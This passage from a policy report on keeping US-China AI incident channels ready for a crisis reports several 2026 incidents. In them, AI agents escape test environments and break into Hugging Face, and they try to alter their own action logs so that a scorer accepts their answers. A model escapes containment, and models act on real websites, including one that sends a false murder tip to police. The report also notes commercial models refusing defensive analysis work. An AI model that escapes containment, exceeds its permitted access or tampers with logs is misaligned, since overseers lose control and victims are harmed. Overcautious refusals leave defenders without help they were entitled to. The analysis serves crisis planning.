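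Bao-Ping Zhu, who had once held the same post, told Reuters that governments could have moved much faster if someone had been there. The CDC replied that the adviser's absence did not affect when it learned of the first cases, and that it had ended the post because China's programme had matured. Neither claim can be tested, but the sequence of events helps somewhat in judging them.

The heads of the two agencies, Robert Redfield and George Gao, spoke by phone within days of Wuhan announcing a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, so contact at the top still worked. On 6 January Washington offered to send a team, but Beijing let no American experts in until mid-February, when they came as part of a World Health Organization mission. Another 33 staff in Beijing could hardly have changed that, because Chinese leaders controlled access.

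Quick's successor might have helped earlier. Former trainees in the field might have mentioned that doctors were falling ill, a sign that the virus was spreading between people, which Chinese officials did not confirm publicly until 20 January. They might also have kept quiet, since the police were reprimanding doctors in Wuhan for sharing warnings. At best, a well-connected adviser would probably have gained the Americans some days of warning, which would have been useful in an epidemic that was doubling every few days. A call between two directors cannot provide that kind of help, and an AI dialogue that kept only its senior contacts would lose it too.

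### The science agreement, 2023 to 2024

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* describes how exchanges under it spread from particle physics to nuclear safety over the next decades. The governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, critics in Congress wanted to let it lapse, and the Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated. The agreement expired on 27 August 2024. The two governments signed a new version on 13 December and backdated it to the day of expiry.

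The 108-day lapse did little visible harm, because negotiators kept talking and individual scientists did not need the agreement to work together. Uncertainty about renewal probably did more damage, since a researcher is unlikely to plan a three-year project under an agreement that expires in six months.

Renewal required a narrower scope. The new agreement covers basic research and excludes what Washington calls critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. It also has stronger rules on data sharing and researcher safety. So the two countries quickly revived their broadest scientific agreement, but without the subject an AI channel would need.

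### Unofficial AI talks during the official silence

The official AI dialogue met in May 2024 and not again until September 2026. In that time the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, met in Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, after earlier meetings in Oxford in 2023 and Beijing in early 2024. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens them to the meetings on nuclear weapons between Eastern and Western scientists that followed the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell.

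The main achievement of the series so far may be continuity. Its founders were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University. All four attended in Venice and again in London, while the official dialogue changed leaders on both sides over the same period. If a government wanted to reach someone in the other country who understood advanced AI and had years of experience discussing it with the other side, they would be obvious people to call.

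The London meeting, on 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with attacks that use AI. Its declaration warned that within a year people with very little technical skill could carry out some state-level cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology would soon follow, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Four weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to start talks, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

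The match is suggestive, but Bessent credited the Mythos model, and officials did not need scientists to tell them to worry about hackers. The idea of an incident line has a clearer history outside government. Ruhl proposed one in Washington in 2024. In May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian at Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong at Fudan University both called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. On 3 September Xiao suggested starting with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and three weeks later the governments announced their incident channel. By then experts in both capitals had been recommending much the same thing, so neither government had to persuade the other to accept an unfamiliar idea.

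The scientific exchanges passed on less technical vocabulary to officials than three years of discussion might suggest. Specialists had spent those years discussing frontier models, yet before the New York talks one analyst still expected officials to be trying to agree on what counts as one. Public accounts of the talks do not mention any of the IDAIS scientists taking part. The scientists' agreement in a declaration is also weak evidence that a trade negotiator or a general would accept the same terms, because people who attend out of a shared worry about the same risks agree fairly easily.

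The Track 1.5 talks are better placed to reach officials. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, less than four weeks before the New York talks, with Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society among the participants. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI on the agenda alongside political trust, trade and other technologies. The series started in 2023 and has met about once a year, with only part of each meeting spent on AI. Participants can use the talks to get a proposal to a ministry, but they are unlikely to learn there how to assess a model.

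AI researchers have a form of contact that nuclear weapons scientists lacked, because they publish much of their work and some companies release their models for anyone to download. Xiao mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in which an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. No official had to approve that help, but it depended on Z.ai's decision to publish the model, and it gave neither government any information about what the other was thinking.

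### Travel and legal risk

Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and she asks for online platforms or meetings in third countries where they can disagree openly. She says they need to be able to attend without fearing that it will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Three of the five IDAIS meetings have already taken place in third countries, either Britain or Italy. The other two were in China, and none were in the United States.

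The Chinese and American governments have both added to the risk. China widened its counter-espionage law in July 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining them clearly. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. American export rules can treat a conversation as an export if it passes controlled technology to a foreigner. Published research is exempt, but the details of a new incident would not yet be published. The United States also put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, so an American engineer who wanted to discuss the Hugging Face incident with the company would have good reason to ask a lawyer first.

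Meeting in a third country solves the travel problem for a planned conference, as it did for IDAIS in Venice and London. It helps less in an emergency, when people would need to talk the same day without travelling. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy planned a computer link between their seismic stations and offices in the two countries to share seismic data and coordinate the project. The AI dialogues could similarly use a secure video line and a list of people cleared to use it, but both governments would have to promise not to punish those people for answering.

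## How much time an AI crisis would leave

A list of experts cleared to take a call is useful only if the crisis lasts long enough for someone to call them. In 2026 several AI systems acted on other people's computers in ways their developers had not intended, and the developers published many of the dates. As far as is publicly known, none of these incidents has required one government to call another, but the dates show how long people took to notice the behaviour, stop it and tell those affected.

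### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the main part of the attack from 8 July, while Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts the first escape attempt around 9 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July.

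Hugging Face noticed an intruder, shut it out and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent and that it did not know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. The two companies first discussed this around then, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

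OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the start of the attack, and a week from its end, to learn what its agents had done. According to Reuters' sources, the company realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement, though Reuters could not establish what made staff search the logs. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. Both accounts could be true. If the announcement did prompt the search, a public blog post did the job of an incident channel in four days.

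Xiao and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both write that a Chinese model helped stop the attack. The model's role is smaller in Hugging Face's own account. The company's automated monitoring flagged the break-in before staff began analysing the attacker's records. Staff first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work. Forlini (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face described no contact with Z.ai or any Chinese official.

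### From alert to shutdown

After July, OpenAI set itself time limits. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to pause the training run or test.

On 20 September, the day Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. There is no public sign that either delegation knew. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said the company could now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.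 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet.

The 35-second limit runs from the moment somebody gives the order to stop. In July, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop until the attack was over, so a faster switch would not have helped. The limit also applies only to jobs that OpenAI controls, so a copy of a model on somebody else's servers would keep running. After the September failure, it is fair to treat 35 seconds as a design target until a real emergency tests it.

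AI agents can take many actions even within the hour that the August rule allows. The agents in the July attack took about 17,600 actions, most of them unsuccessful, over roughly five days, an average of nearly 150 an hour. At that pace, agents would take about 7,000 actions in the 48 hours that the US-China defence hotline allows for a response.

### Incidents that surfaced months later

Other incidents did little damage but took much longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites when they should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

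An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police found out when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though by the Associated Press' dates it took 81 days.

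Another case took even longer. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives these figures.

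| Incident | Began | Developer found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 or 9 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI research model goes online | 20 September | 20 September | late September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | by 7 October | 9 October |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |

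These dates come from two American companies that chose to publish them. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, including any that have gone unnoticed for a year, so the typical delay is probably longer than it appears. Detection at OpenAI seems to have become faster between July and September, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

### A fast incident that crosses a border

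The Hugging Face case stayed inside the United States. If the company had been Chinese and the dates had been the same, the Chinese government would have wanted to know within hours whether the agent was American, whether it was still running and what it had taken.

On 17 July, Washington could easily have given an honest answer that was wrong. If American officials had asked the leading companies whether the agent was theirs, OpenAI would presumably have said it knew of nothing, because it was still trying to find out whether it was a victim. If Washington had passed that on as a denial, OpenAI's announcement four days later would have made the denial look like a lie. An experienced official would more likely have said that the companies were searching their records and given a time for the next message.

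The agents used accounts on four outside services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. If one of those services had been in China, American officials would have had to ask Beijing to get the account closed and its records saved. They too would have needed help within hours, because the agents were active for only a few days.

Staffing would probably be the first thing to fail in a dormant channel. The July intrusion began on a Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. A government that has let its contact point lapse is unlikely to have anyone on call at weekends. Even if a duty officer acknowledged the message, someone would still have to know which engineer to call at which company.

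That person would then have to keep following the incident for weeks. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July reported access to some internal datasets and credentials. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company's reconstruction of 27 July added much more about what the attackers had done. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed the accounts on other services. If Beijing had received one good message on 16 July and no updates, its information would have been 12 days out of date by then.

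### A slow incident found late

When a company discovers that its model did something abroad six months ago, there is usually nothing left to shut down. The other government needs to hear what happened and when, so that it can check its own records before it deletes them. It may also want a say in what becomes public. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names from its October report, partly at their request.

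The time available in such a case runs from the discovery of the incident until the company publishes, so it can be short. OpenAI published a day after finding its agents responsible. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police two days before its report came out, and its January incident became public between 9 and 39 days after it was found. A government can ask a company to wait, but the victim may resent the delay, as the police did. Beijing would surely resent learning from a company's website that an American model had been inside a Chinese ministry.

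The missing rules would do the most harm here. With nobody pressing for a message and no agreed threshold for sending one, an official has little reason to send it. If a model had sent its false tip to the police in Shanghai, an American official could reasonably have decided that a piece of spam did not warrant a call, while a Chinese official might have seen foreign interference in a murder inquiry. An unsent warning would also be hard for either side to notice.

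The notifying government would also have to correct itself without looking deceitful. If Washington had told Beijing of three incidents on 30 July, it would have had to add a fourth within weeks. Officials who had dealt with each other for years might accept that a search of 141,000 transcripts can miss an incident. Officials new to each other would be more likely to suspect that Washington had been hiding the fourth.

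Explanations take time even between friendly countries. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise it had set, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later. It examined why the model had behaved as it did, which takes longer than warning a victim. But a rival government would also want to know why before it believed that an incident was an accident. Because a government ran the agent in this exercise, an agreement limited to government agents could have covered it.

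### An AI error that looks like an attack

No public incident of 2026 involved one country's military mistaking an AI failure for an attack, so the time available has to be inferred from older crises. Xiao writes that such a mistake could arise from a false warning, a misclassified object, or a cyber operation that an AI system carries out without orders. The hotline exchanges of June 1967 took 27 to 74 minutes. In 1962, before there was a hotline, one message took about 12 hours to arrive.

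The July attack shows how hard it would be to establish that nobody meant any harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report found that the agents had run every destructive command in a mode that only simulates the effect. He concluded that they were not trying to break things, but he worked that out afterwards, from the complete records. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined OpenAI's transcripts, found that the agents had also tried to alter the logs of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their answers. If American officials offered such logs to Beijing as proof of an accident, they would first have to show that the logs had not been altered.

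Both governments would enter a crisis distrusting each other's technology. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. A serious fault in either country's AI would confirm the suspicions that many officials on the other side already held.

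Within minutes, a government should ask whether the other side's leaders ordered the action, then ask them to hold back while both sides investigate. Leaders can truthfully say right away whether they ordered it, whereas OpenAI took 12 days to find out what its own models had done. "We did not order this" is therefore a safer first message than "this was an accident", which may turn out to be false.

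The main obstacle would be getting leaders' permission to answer, as it was with the military lines that leaders had closed. Those lines took between a few days and many months to reopen. Beijing would be most likely to take a call if it feared an attack and wanted reassurance that none was coming, as it did in 2020.

### Companies may get there sooner

In the incidents of 2026, companies mostly dealt with the victims themselves. OpenAI and Hugging Face were discussing the attack around the day OpenAI found the evidence. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, gave its staff access to models for cyber defence and promised to notify the other services directly. Anthropic notified everyone its models had affected. Security engineers in any country can send a warning to a published address without waiting for a foreign ministry, and Hugging Face invites people to do this. Governments could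 decide that their main task is to protect this contact and otherwise not interfere.

That would probably be enough for many small incidents, even between the United States and China. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so OpenAI had little to fear from writing to the victim. A company writing to a Chinese ministry would first consult its lawyers, and perhaps the White House. Reuters reported that OpenAI's executives were preparing a possible stock market listing, which gives a company a reason to be careful about what it admits. Hugging Face had also called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the cause. In a cross-border case, the police or the security services might have taken over by then, leaving engineers less free to write to each other.

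Companies also cannot vouch for a government's intentions. If an American model damaged a Chinese power grid, its developer could hand over the technical evidence, but Beijing would also want Washington to state that no American agency was involved. Because both governments would need the company's evidence and the company would need Washington's assurance to accompany it, the company's head start would help only if officials knew whom to ask for the evidence.

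### Could a dormant channel be ready in time?

The table sets the time each kind of crisis leaves against the revival times known so far.

| Crisis | Time available | Could a dormant channel be ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast software incident | hours to about three days | Only if staff are still in post and leaders agree the same day |
| Slow incident found late | one day to about five weeks | A simple line, yes; a lapsed dialogue, no |
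| Error that looks like an attack | minutes to hours, going by older crises | No, unless both leaders already want to talk |

The 2026 restart of the AI dialogue took just over four months from the leaders' decision to the first meeting, longer than officials would have in any of these crises. They would work faster in a crisis, but they would still have to agree on terms first.

A phone line could return much sooner. The two Koreas reopened theirs in October 2021, five days after Kim Jong Un said he would. If two governments had decided on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, to reopen an AI line and had moved as quickly, it would have been working on 21 July. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for eight days, and OpenAI was publicly saying that the agents were its own.

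## How much regular contact keeps a channel ready

A dormant AI channel probably could not be revived in time for a fast-moving incident, so governments that want one for emergencies have to keep it in use. The cheapest way is to keep a current list of contact points, and testing the line on a schedule costs only a little more. Regular technical meetings with joint exercises take money, travel and political effort. A centre staffed day and night costs the most.

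| Upkeep | What it preserves | What it does not preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Current contact list | the name and number of someone to call | skills, shared vocabulary, any assurance that the person will answer |
| Line tested on schedule | a working connection and staff who pick up | technical judgement, agreement on what deserves a message |
| Technical meetings with exercises | people who know each other, vocabulary, rules | cover at night and at weekends |
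| Permanently staffed centre | cover at all hours, practice with real notices | vocabulary for new AI models, unless the meetings continue |

None of these guarantees that staff will be allowed to answer. Leaders can order a well-staffed centre not to answer as easily as an office with one telephone. But a standing arrangement gives them a chance to grant small permissions in advance, such as allowing a duty officer to confirm that a warning has arrived.

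### Keeping the list current

Governments already share many contact lists. Dominioni (2023) compared ten of them, on subjects from biological weapons to cybercrime, in *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. One is the cyber incident list of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia. In 2022 he interviewed people who worked with the lists, and their most common complaint was that the contact details were out of date. They also said that some contacts stayed silent for long periods, some offices lost what they knew when one official left because nobody had arranged a handover, and some governments had given the job to a junior official or a low-ranking agency.

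Dominioni pooled his results, so they do not show how the OSCE's list compared with the others. On average, two people looked after each list, usually alongside other duties. Often they did not know whether member states used it.

A US-China list of AI contacts would be much shorter, but officials would still change jobs. OEWG (2023), the UN working group that designed a worldwide directory of cyber contacts, proposed letting states nominate either an office or a named person. An office number keeps working when an official leaves, though the replacement may not know what the calls are for. A named person knows the subject but may have moved to another post by the time of a call. The list could easily include both. Most of the 41 governments that answered Dominioni's survey also wanted both diplomatic and technical contacts, which would suit AI.

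People who ran the contact lists had also received suspicious updates, sent from unknown addresses or by someone who did not normally handle the matter. Between rivals this could be dangerous, because anyone who wanted to disrupt the channel could send Beijing a false number for the American contact. Dominioni recommends checking such changes with the foreign ministry, which takes one phone call.

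### What happened when the UN tested its list

The UN's directory of cyber contacts opened in May 2024, and more than 120 countries have joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. Every six months the UN's disarmament office sends each contact an unannounced e-mail and asks for a reply within 48 hours. The official who runs these tests described the 10 December 2024 test to member states (transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, 2025).

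Of 281 contacts, 179 (64 per cent) replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 never replied. The briefing does not account for the other 13. Every contact replied in 46 countries, some replied in another 46, and none replied in 20.

The average country had 2.5 contacts, and about 28 per cent of contacts did not reply at all, counting the unexplained 13. If contacts failed independently, the chance of an average country being completely silent would be about 4 per cent (0.28 to the power of 2.5), but 18 per cent of countries were silent. Countries with only one contact account for some of the difference, but silence also seems to affect whole governments. A second contact therefore adds less than it appears to if both depend on the same neglected arrangement.

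The result is poor for such an easy test. The directory was only seven months old, so most of its details should have been current, and contacts only had to confirm that the message had arrived. The timing and junk filters may explain some of the missing replies. The official conceded that the date was close to Christmas, and she asked governments to save the sender's address so that the test would not go to their junk folders. She also sent a formal note to the UN missions of states whose contacts had not replied. This was a sensible follow-up, because a mission can find out who should have answered.

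A reply within 48 hours is weak evidence that a contact would answer within one hour. The US-China defence hotline allows 48 hours for a reply, so an AI channel tested to the UN's 48-hour standard would be no faster.

### How often to test

Regular tests also limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a line fails at a random moment, the fault goes undetected for half the testing interval on average. That was about half an hour with the hourly messages on the US-Soviet hotline, and it is three months with the UN's tests. With weekly tests, a fault on an AI line would go unnoticed for an average of three and a half days, longer than the July intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. A daily test would take a few minutes and cut the average to 12 hours. Some tests should take place at night and on weekends, when a neglected desk is most likely to be empty.

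The International Health Regulations set a stricter rule than the UN's cyber office does. They require every country to have a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. When the WHO asks about a suspected outbreak, the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply or an acknowledgement. Separating the acknowledgement from the full answer is a good idea for AI too, because a government can confirm receipt long before its engineers know what happened.

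But the rule did not produce a quick answer when the WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020. Chinese officials did not provide information until 3 January, even though the focal point existed and the deadline was clear. As with the American test calls that Beijing answered, a contact who can be reached may still wait for instructions before saying anything useful.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests more than whether countries can be reached. It runs exercises of three sizes under the conventions that governments signed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The smallest check only whether national contact points notice a message and respond. In the mid-sized ones, officials practise particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms or asking other countries for help. The largest take place every three to five years and simulate a severe accident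 from start to finish. The one in June 2025 simulated an accident at the Cernavodă nuclear plant in Romania.

An AI line could borrow this progression. Daily tests would show that the line works. Once a month, one side could send a fictional incident notice, plainly marked as an exercise, and the other would have to acknowledge it, find an engineer and send back one sensible technical question. Timing each step would give the two sides a dozen measurements a year of how quickly the channel produces a competent answer, and a slower result would be a sign that it was decaying. Even perfect results would be weak evidence of how the channel would work in a political crisis, when leaders might withhold permission to use it, because they have no reason to do so in a drill.

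### Meetings and the interval between them

Test messages keep duty officers in practice, but delegations have to meet to agree on what counts as an escaped model. The forgetting model gives a rough idea of how often they need to do so. If *λ* is the monthly retention rate, a fraction *λ*ⁿ of the delegations' shared experience remains after *n* months without a meeting. The table shows how much of the experience delegates had after one meeting would remain just before the next, at a low rate of loss, at the rate measured in ambulance companies and at the highest rate from the wartime shipyards.

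| Monthly loss | Meeting every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 11% | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 42% | 18% | 3% |

A long-running dialogue also accumulates experience, which the percentages do not show. Let each meeting add one unit, and let *S* be the stock just before a meeting. The stock rises to *S* + 1 and then decays until the next meeting. Once the dialogue has run for some time, the gain and loss balance, so *S* = *λ*ⁿ(*S* + 1), which gives:

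*S* = *λ*ⁿ ÷ (1 − *λ*ⁿ)

If delegates lose 5 per cent of their experience each month, those who meet every three months arrive with about six meetings' worth, and those who meet once a year arrive with 1.2. At 25 per cent, the figures are 0.7 and 0.03. Delegates who meet once a year at that higher rate would start almost from nothing at each meeting, even if the dialogue were twenty years old.

Slowing the loss of experience helps more than meeting more often. With a 5 per cent monthly loss, a channel that meets yearly still has 54 per cent of its experience when the next meeting comes. With a 25 per cent monthly loss, a channel that meets quarterly has only 42 per cent. A government that can make only one improvement should probably keep its delegates in post longer and make them hand over properly when they leave. The yearly Incidents at Sea reviews worked despite long gaps partly because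 the navies encountered each other's ships all year. AI officials would have no such practice between meetings.

Nobody knows the true rate for an AI dialogue. New models also make some of the shared knowledge obsolete, even if everyone remembers it. Quarterly technical meetings look like a reasonable hedge, since they would keep at least 42 per cent at any of these rates. Monthly meetings would raise the worst case to 75 per cent but add only nine percentage points at the slow rate, and busy officials would soon start sending deputies. The calculation would then no longer apply, because it assumes the same people come back.

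Some meetings can be held online. In March 2025 the UN's disarmament office planned an online exercise in which its cyber contacts would exchange information about a fictional incident. Each session was to last three hours, with four dates to suit different time zones. The office could afford to run it only in English. Interpreters would add to the cost for Washington and Beijing, but a quarterly exercise of this length would still be cheap.

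### A permanently staffed centre

Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and someone who works 40 of them also has holidays and sick days. Keeping both a translator and an engineer on duty at all times takes about ten. The hotline's American terminal had twelve people for the same reason.

Elmgren and Koh suggest modelling an AI centre on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which send and receive arms control notices. A State Department official directs the American centre, and a senior military officer, usually from the Air Force, is the deputy. An AI centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, the government's model-testing office. A diplomat and a specialist would then already be working in the same office when an emergency began.

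It is hard to give the staff of an AI channel enough to do. The nuclear centres had a steady flow of notices because treaties required them. No treaty requires such notices for AI, and only a few of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 would have justified a message to Beijing. Engineers who can judge an advanced model are also scarce and would not stay long in a job with little to do. It would be cheaper to have duty officers who already work around the clock, such as those at the nuclear centre, take the first call and then ring an AI specialist at home. Reaching a specialist within an hour would be fast enough for most incidents of the kind seen so far, but not for a military false alarm.

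If Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange routine notices, such as announcements of large tests that might affect systems outside the laboratory or corrections to published incident reports, the channel's staff would have something to handle every week. Sending real messages regularly would also show them which parts of the form were unclear.

### Proposals for the US-China channel

Outside experts disagree about which part of the new AI channel to develop first. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because both governments still need to build their own expertise. The contact points could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures. She also proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

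Her order is practical because governments can exchange names in days, without first agreeing on the definition of a frontier model. But they may stop there, as many of the governments in Dominioni's study seem to have done. Agreeing on a date for the first exercise when they exchange names would help.

Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, emphasize a habit of talking before the first crisis. Elmgren and Koh would keep the incident line "operationally warm" through regular non-emergency exchanges. These would be voluntary, limited to factual, technical information, and would leave out disputes over blame. For a common form, they point to existing schemes for describing AI incidents, such as the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Two governments that started from such a scheme would have a draft to discuss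 at their first meeting, which is much quicker than designing a form themselves.

They would also place the line inside or close to the intergovernmental dialogue, so that the people who define an incident work next to the people who report one. But disruptions to the dialogue could then affect the line too, as happened to the defence hotline in 2022 when Beijing cancelled the military talks around it. If the two governments want the AI line to keep working through a dispute, each should probably treat it as a technical service, with its own staff and test schedule, and leave it out of summit announcements.

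Godek and Elmgren propose a more elaborate dialogue, in which a coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. They adapt the format of the US-China maritime safety talks, and argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical. The maritime talks have lasted since 1998, which is good evidence for the format, but they stopped for 20 months after August 2022. A regular, narrow dialogue therefore does not protect a channel from a political decision.

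Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to take at least one to two years. Diplomats and security officials would supervise expert bodies that compare ways of testing models. Small confidence-building steps would begin with risks both governments already recognise, such as hacking and biological weapons. Asia Society thinks weapons-related risks might be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants dangerous abilities to reach third parties. In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published a revised safety framework that grades AI risks and covers loss of control. The framework could give officials a starting point for shared definitions.

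Several layers of contact help if one can continue when another stops. The US-Soviet atomic energy exchanges held up better than other US-Soviet exchanges in 1982, probably because they included experiments that both sides wanted to finish. An AI testing group with a joint project under way would have a better chance of surviving than one that met only to exchange presentations.

### Who should attend, and what they should discuss

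MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies. They say the 2024 Geneva meeting was disappointing because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which led the talks to drift into politics and trade.

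Asia Society, by contrast, counts the same Americans as generalists. Both descriptions are understandable, since someone who works on technology policy looks like an expert beside a diplomat and a generalist beside someone who tests models for a living. Officials who ask for "technical experts" at the next meeting should say which kind. Policy specialists may be enough to define what counts as a reportable incident, but people who have investigated an escaped agent would be much better at judging whether a notice is believable.

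Matching senior officials is easier. In July there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee. An official of that rank can get decisions made, but his presence also turns a technical meeting into a political event, which is harder to schedule and which there is more to gain by cancelling. Perhaps senior officials should meet once or twice a year and give the engineers a mandate to meet in between.

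MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose treating the dialogue as a negotiation. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They suggest that the governments commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is possible, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider it too ambitious for the next phase.

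This advice is too cautious about the incident line, which the governments have since announced, because an alert system needs a few agreed thresholds, even if they fall well short of red lines. But it makes sense for the rest of the agenda. Exchanges that require no concessions give both sides less to argue about, and officials can hold one every quarter without waiting for a breakthrough.

The proposal also excludes export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent did the same when he proposed the alert system in New York on 20 September. Beijing had not said by the next morning whether it accepted, but it confirmed its agreement within days. Chips remained an issue between the two countries even though the talks excluded them, because the same officials handle trade.

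Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, asked 13 people to rate twelve subjects for official talks by feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six were participants in unofficial AI talks or other safety experts. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every subject. When Kimmel combined both scores, preventing AI from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons ranked near the top, along with risks from non-state actors.

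The sample is tiny, and Kimmel recruited most of it from his own contacts. The gap between the groups is still worth taking seriously because the former officials have seen more of these talks fail. But their low scores concern meaningful progress on policy, and a channel can stay ready without it. Delegates who meet every quarter and disagree about nuclear risk still learn each other's vocabulary and know whom to call.

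### The case against regular talks

Critics object mostly to the meetings, since a list of phone numbers gives a rival little to exploit. Their best-supported objection is that regular talks give the rival leverage. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that Beijing may demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Beijing has also withdrawn from talks to punish Washington, and the more Washington depends on an AI dialogue, the more a withdrawal would hurt.

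Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side will use a channel as leverage if both fear the same dangers. They see signs that Beijing shares these fears. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has repeatedly called for early warning systems. But shared fear of an accidental war over Taiwan did not guarantee contact between the two governments. A better safeguard is to keep the meetings dull, so that a cancellation would attract little attention, and never to offer concessions for attendance. Washington would also have to avoid using safety talks to press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

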